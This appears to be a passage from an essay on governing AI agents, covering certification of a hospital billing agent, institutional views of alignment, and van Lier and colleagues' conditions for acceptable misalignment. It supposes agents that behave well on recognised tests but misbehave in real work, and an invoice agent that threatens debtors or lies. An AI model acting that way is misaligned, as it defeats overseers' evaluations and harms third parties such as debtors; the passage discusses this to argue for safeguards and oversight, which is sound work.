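A related worry is that a bad certificate is worse than none. A hospital that knows its billing agent is untested will keep a person in charge. If the agent has failed only two of 1,000 tests, the hospital may let it work alone, and in the hypothetical case it would then misbehave in one task in 20.

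This objection is harder to answer than the one about timing, because the hospital's manager won't read the assessor's caveats, however well informed the assessor is. Narrower certificates would partly answer it, each covering a version of the agent for a stated use and period. The certificate could also give separate results for tests the agent recognised as tests and tests it didn't, beside the failure rate in a sample of real work. A large gap between these figures would be a warning even to someone who knew nothing about evaluation awareness.

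The rest of the answer is to keep safeguards that don't depend on the agent's good behaviour, even when the agent is certified. If the agent can't open patients' records, the hospital loses less when the certificate turns out to be wrong. Sellers will resist this because much of what they are selling is an agent that can work without such limits.

### Why training alone may not be enough

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of AI alignment to incomplete contracting suggests that alignment is partly an institutional problem. People keep incomplete contracts reasonably well because courts, professions and neighbours fill the gaps and punish abuse. If humans rely on these institutions to stay aligned with one another, there is little reason to expect training alone to align machines.

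Standards can supply some of what an agent's instructions leave out. An invoice agent with no instruction about neighbours could consult a published debt-collection code that forbids revealing a debt to third parties. Designers could train the agent on that code, and a debtor could cite it in a complaint. Training also can't settle whom an agent should serve. An agent perfectly faithful to its creditor could still ruin a debtor, who never signed the contract and is protected only by rules from outside it.

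Institutions also depend on training. A human debt collector who considers threatening someone may fear losing a job or a court case. An AI agent doing the same job has nothing comparable to lose, so the penalty falls on the company, which then has to change the agent. If its engineers don't know how, a fine only makes the company poorer or more cautious about using the agent. The institutional view is a good argument against relying on training alone, but it gives little reason to spend less on alignment research.

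### How much misalignment to tolerate

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, think that the aim of maximising alignment is itself mistaken. Writing in October about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, they argue that full alignment is impossible. Besides the familiar disagreements over whose values to choose, values change over time, and designers may be unable to convey all their complexity to a machine. Some misalignment will always remain, and even a very closely aligned robot might learn something intolerable. Designers should therefore ask which failures society can accept.

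They compare the task with building a playground. Children will fall, so the builder limits the height, softens the ground and removes sharp edges. For robots, they propose that the remaining risk is acceptable only under three conditions. The builders must have credibly limited the possible harm, including how many people it could affect and whether it could be reversed. There must be a public justification that considers who bears the risk. And people must be able to revise the judgement when circumstances change, for example when hotter summers make playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

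The robots would enter society in stages. Developers would first make a robot's abilities and limits clear, partly by removing misleading features such as eyes that can't see. A group of experts would decide where it may work. The robot would then learn in an organisation such as a hospital, under several overseers, and the behaviour that proved acceptable there would set the limits for any use in private homes. At each stage, someone could stop the process or send the robot back.

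The argument that perfect alignment is impossible is convincing but limited. Because people disagree about values, no invoice agent will please both creditors and debtors. Almost everybody opposes an agent that lies or breaks into servers, however, so this disagreement doesn't show that anyone must tolerate one. Those failures come from the difficulty of training, and research may reduce them a great deal. The AI Act already requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, so the contribution is the conditions for calling that risk acceptable.

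Those conditions are easier to meet for robots than for language models. A hospital robot's wheels limit where it can go, and staff can learn what to expect. An agent with internet access can take a far wider range of actions, and a company can supply it to thousands of customers in a day. Van Lier and colleagues leave such systems to future work. Still, a supplier could start the invoice agent with one firm and small debts, and give it more freedom only if a sample of real messages justified it.

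Most debtors could probably tolerate the hypothetical 5% failure rate if the failures were clumsy apologies. But if they were threats, an agent that sends 100,000 messages a month would make 5,000 of them, and the limit would be indefensible even though it sounds small. The creditor's willingness to buy the agent doesn't justify the risk, because the creditor gets the benefit while debtors receive the threats. Under van Lier and colleagues' conditions, debtors' representatives would have to be able to challenge the figure, and to do so again whenever the supplier changed the model.
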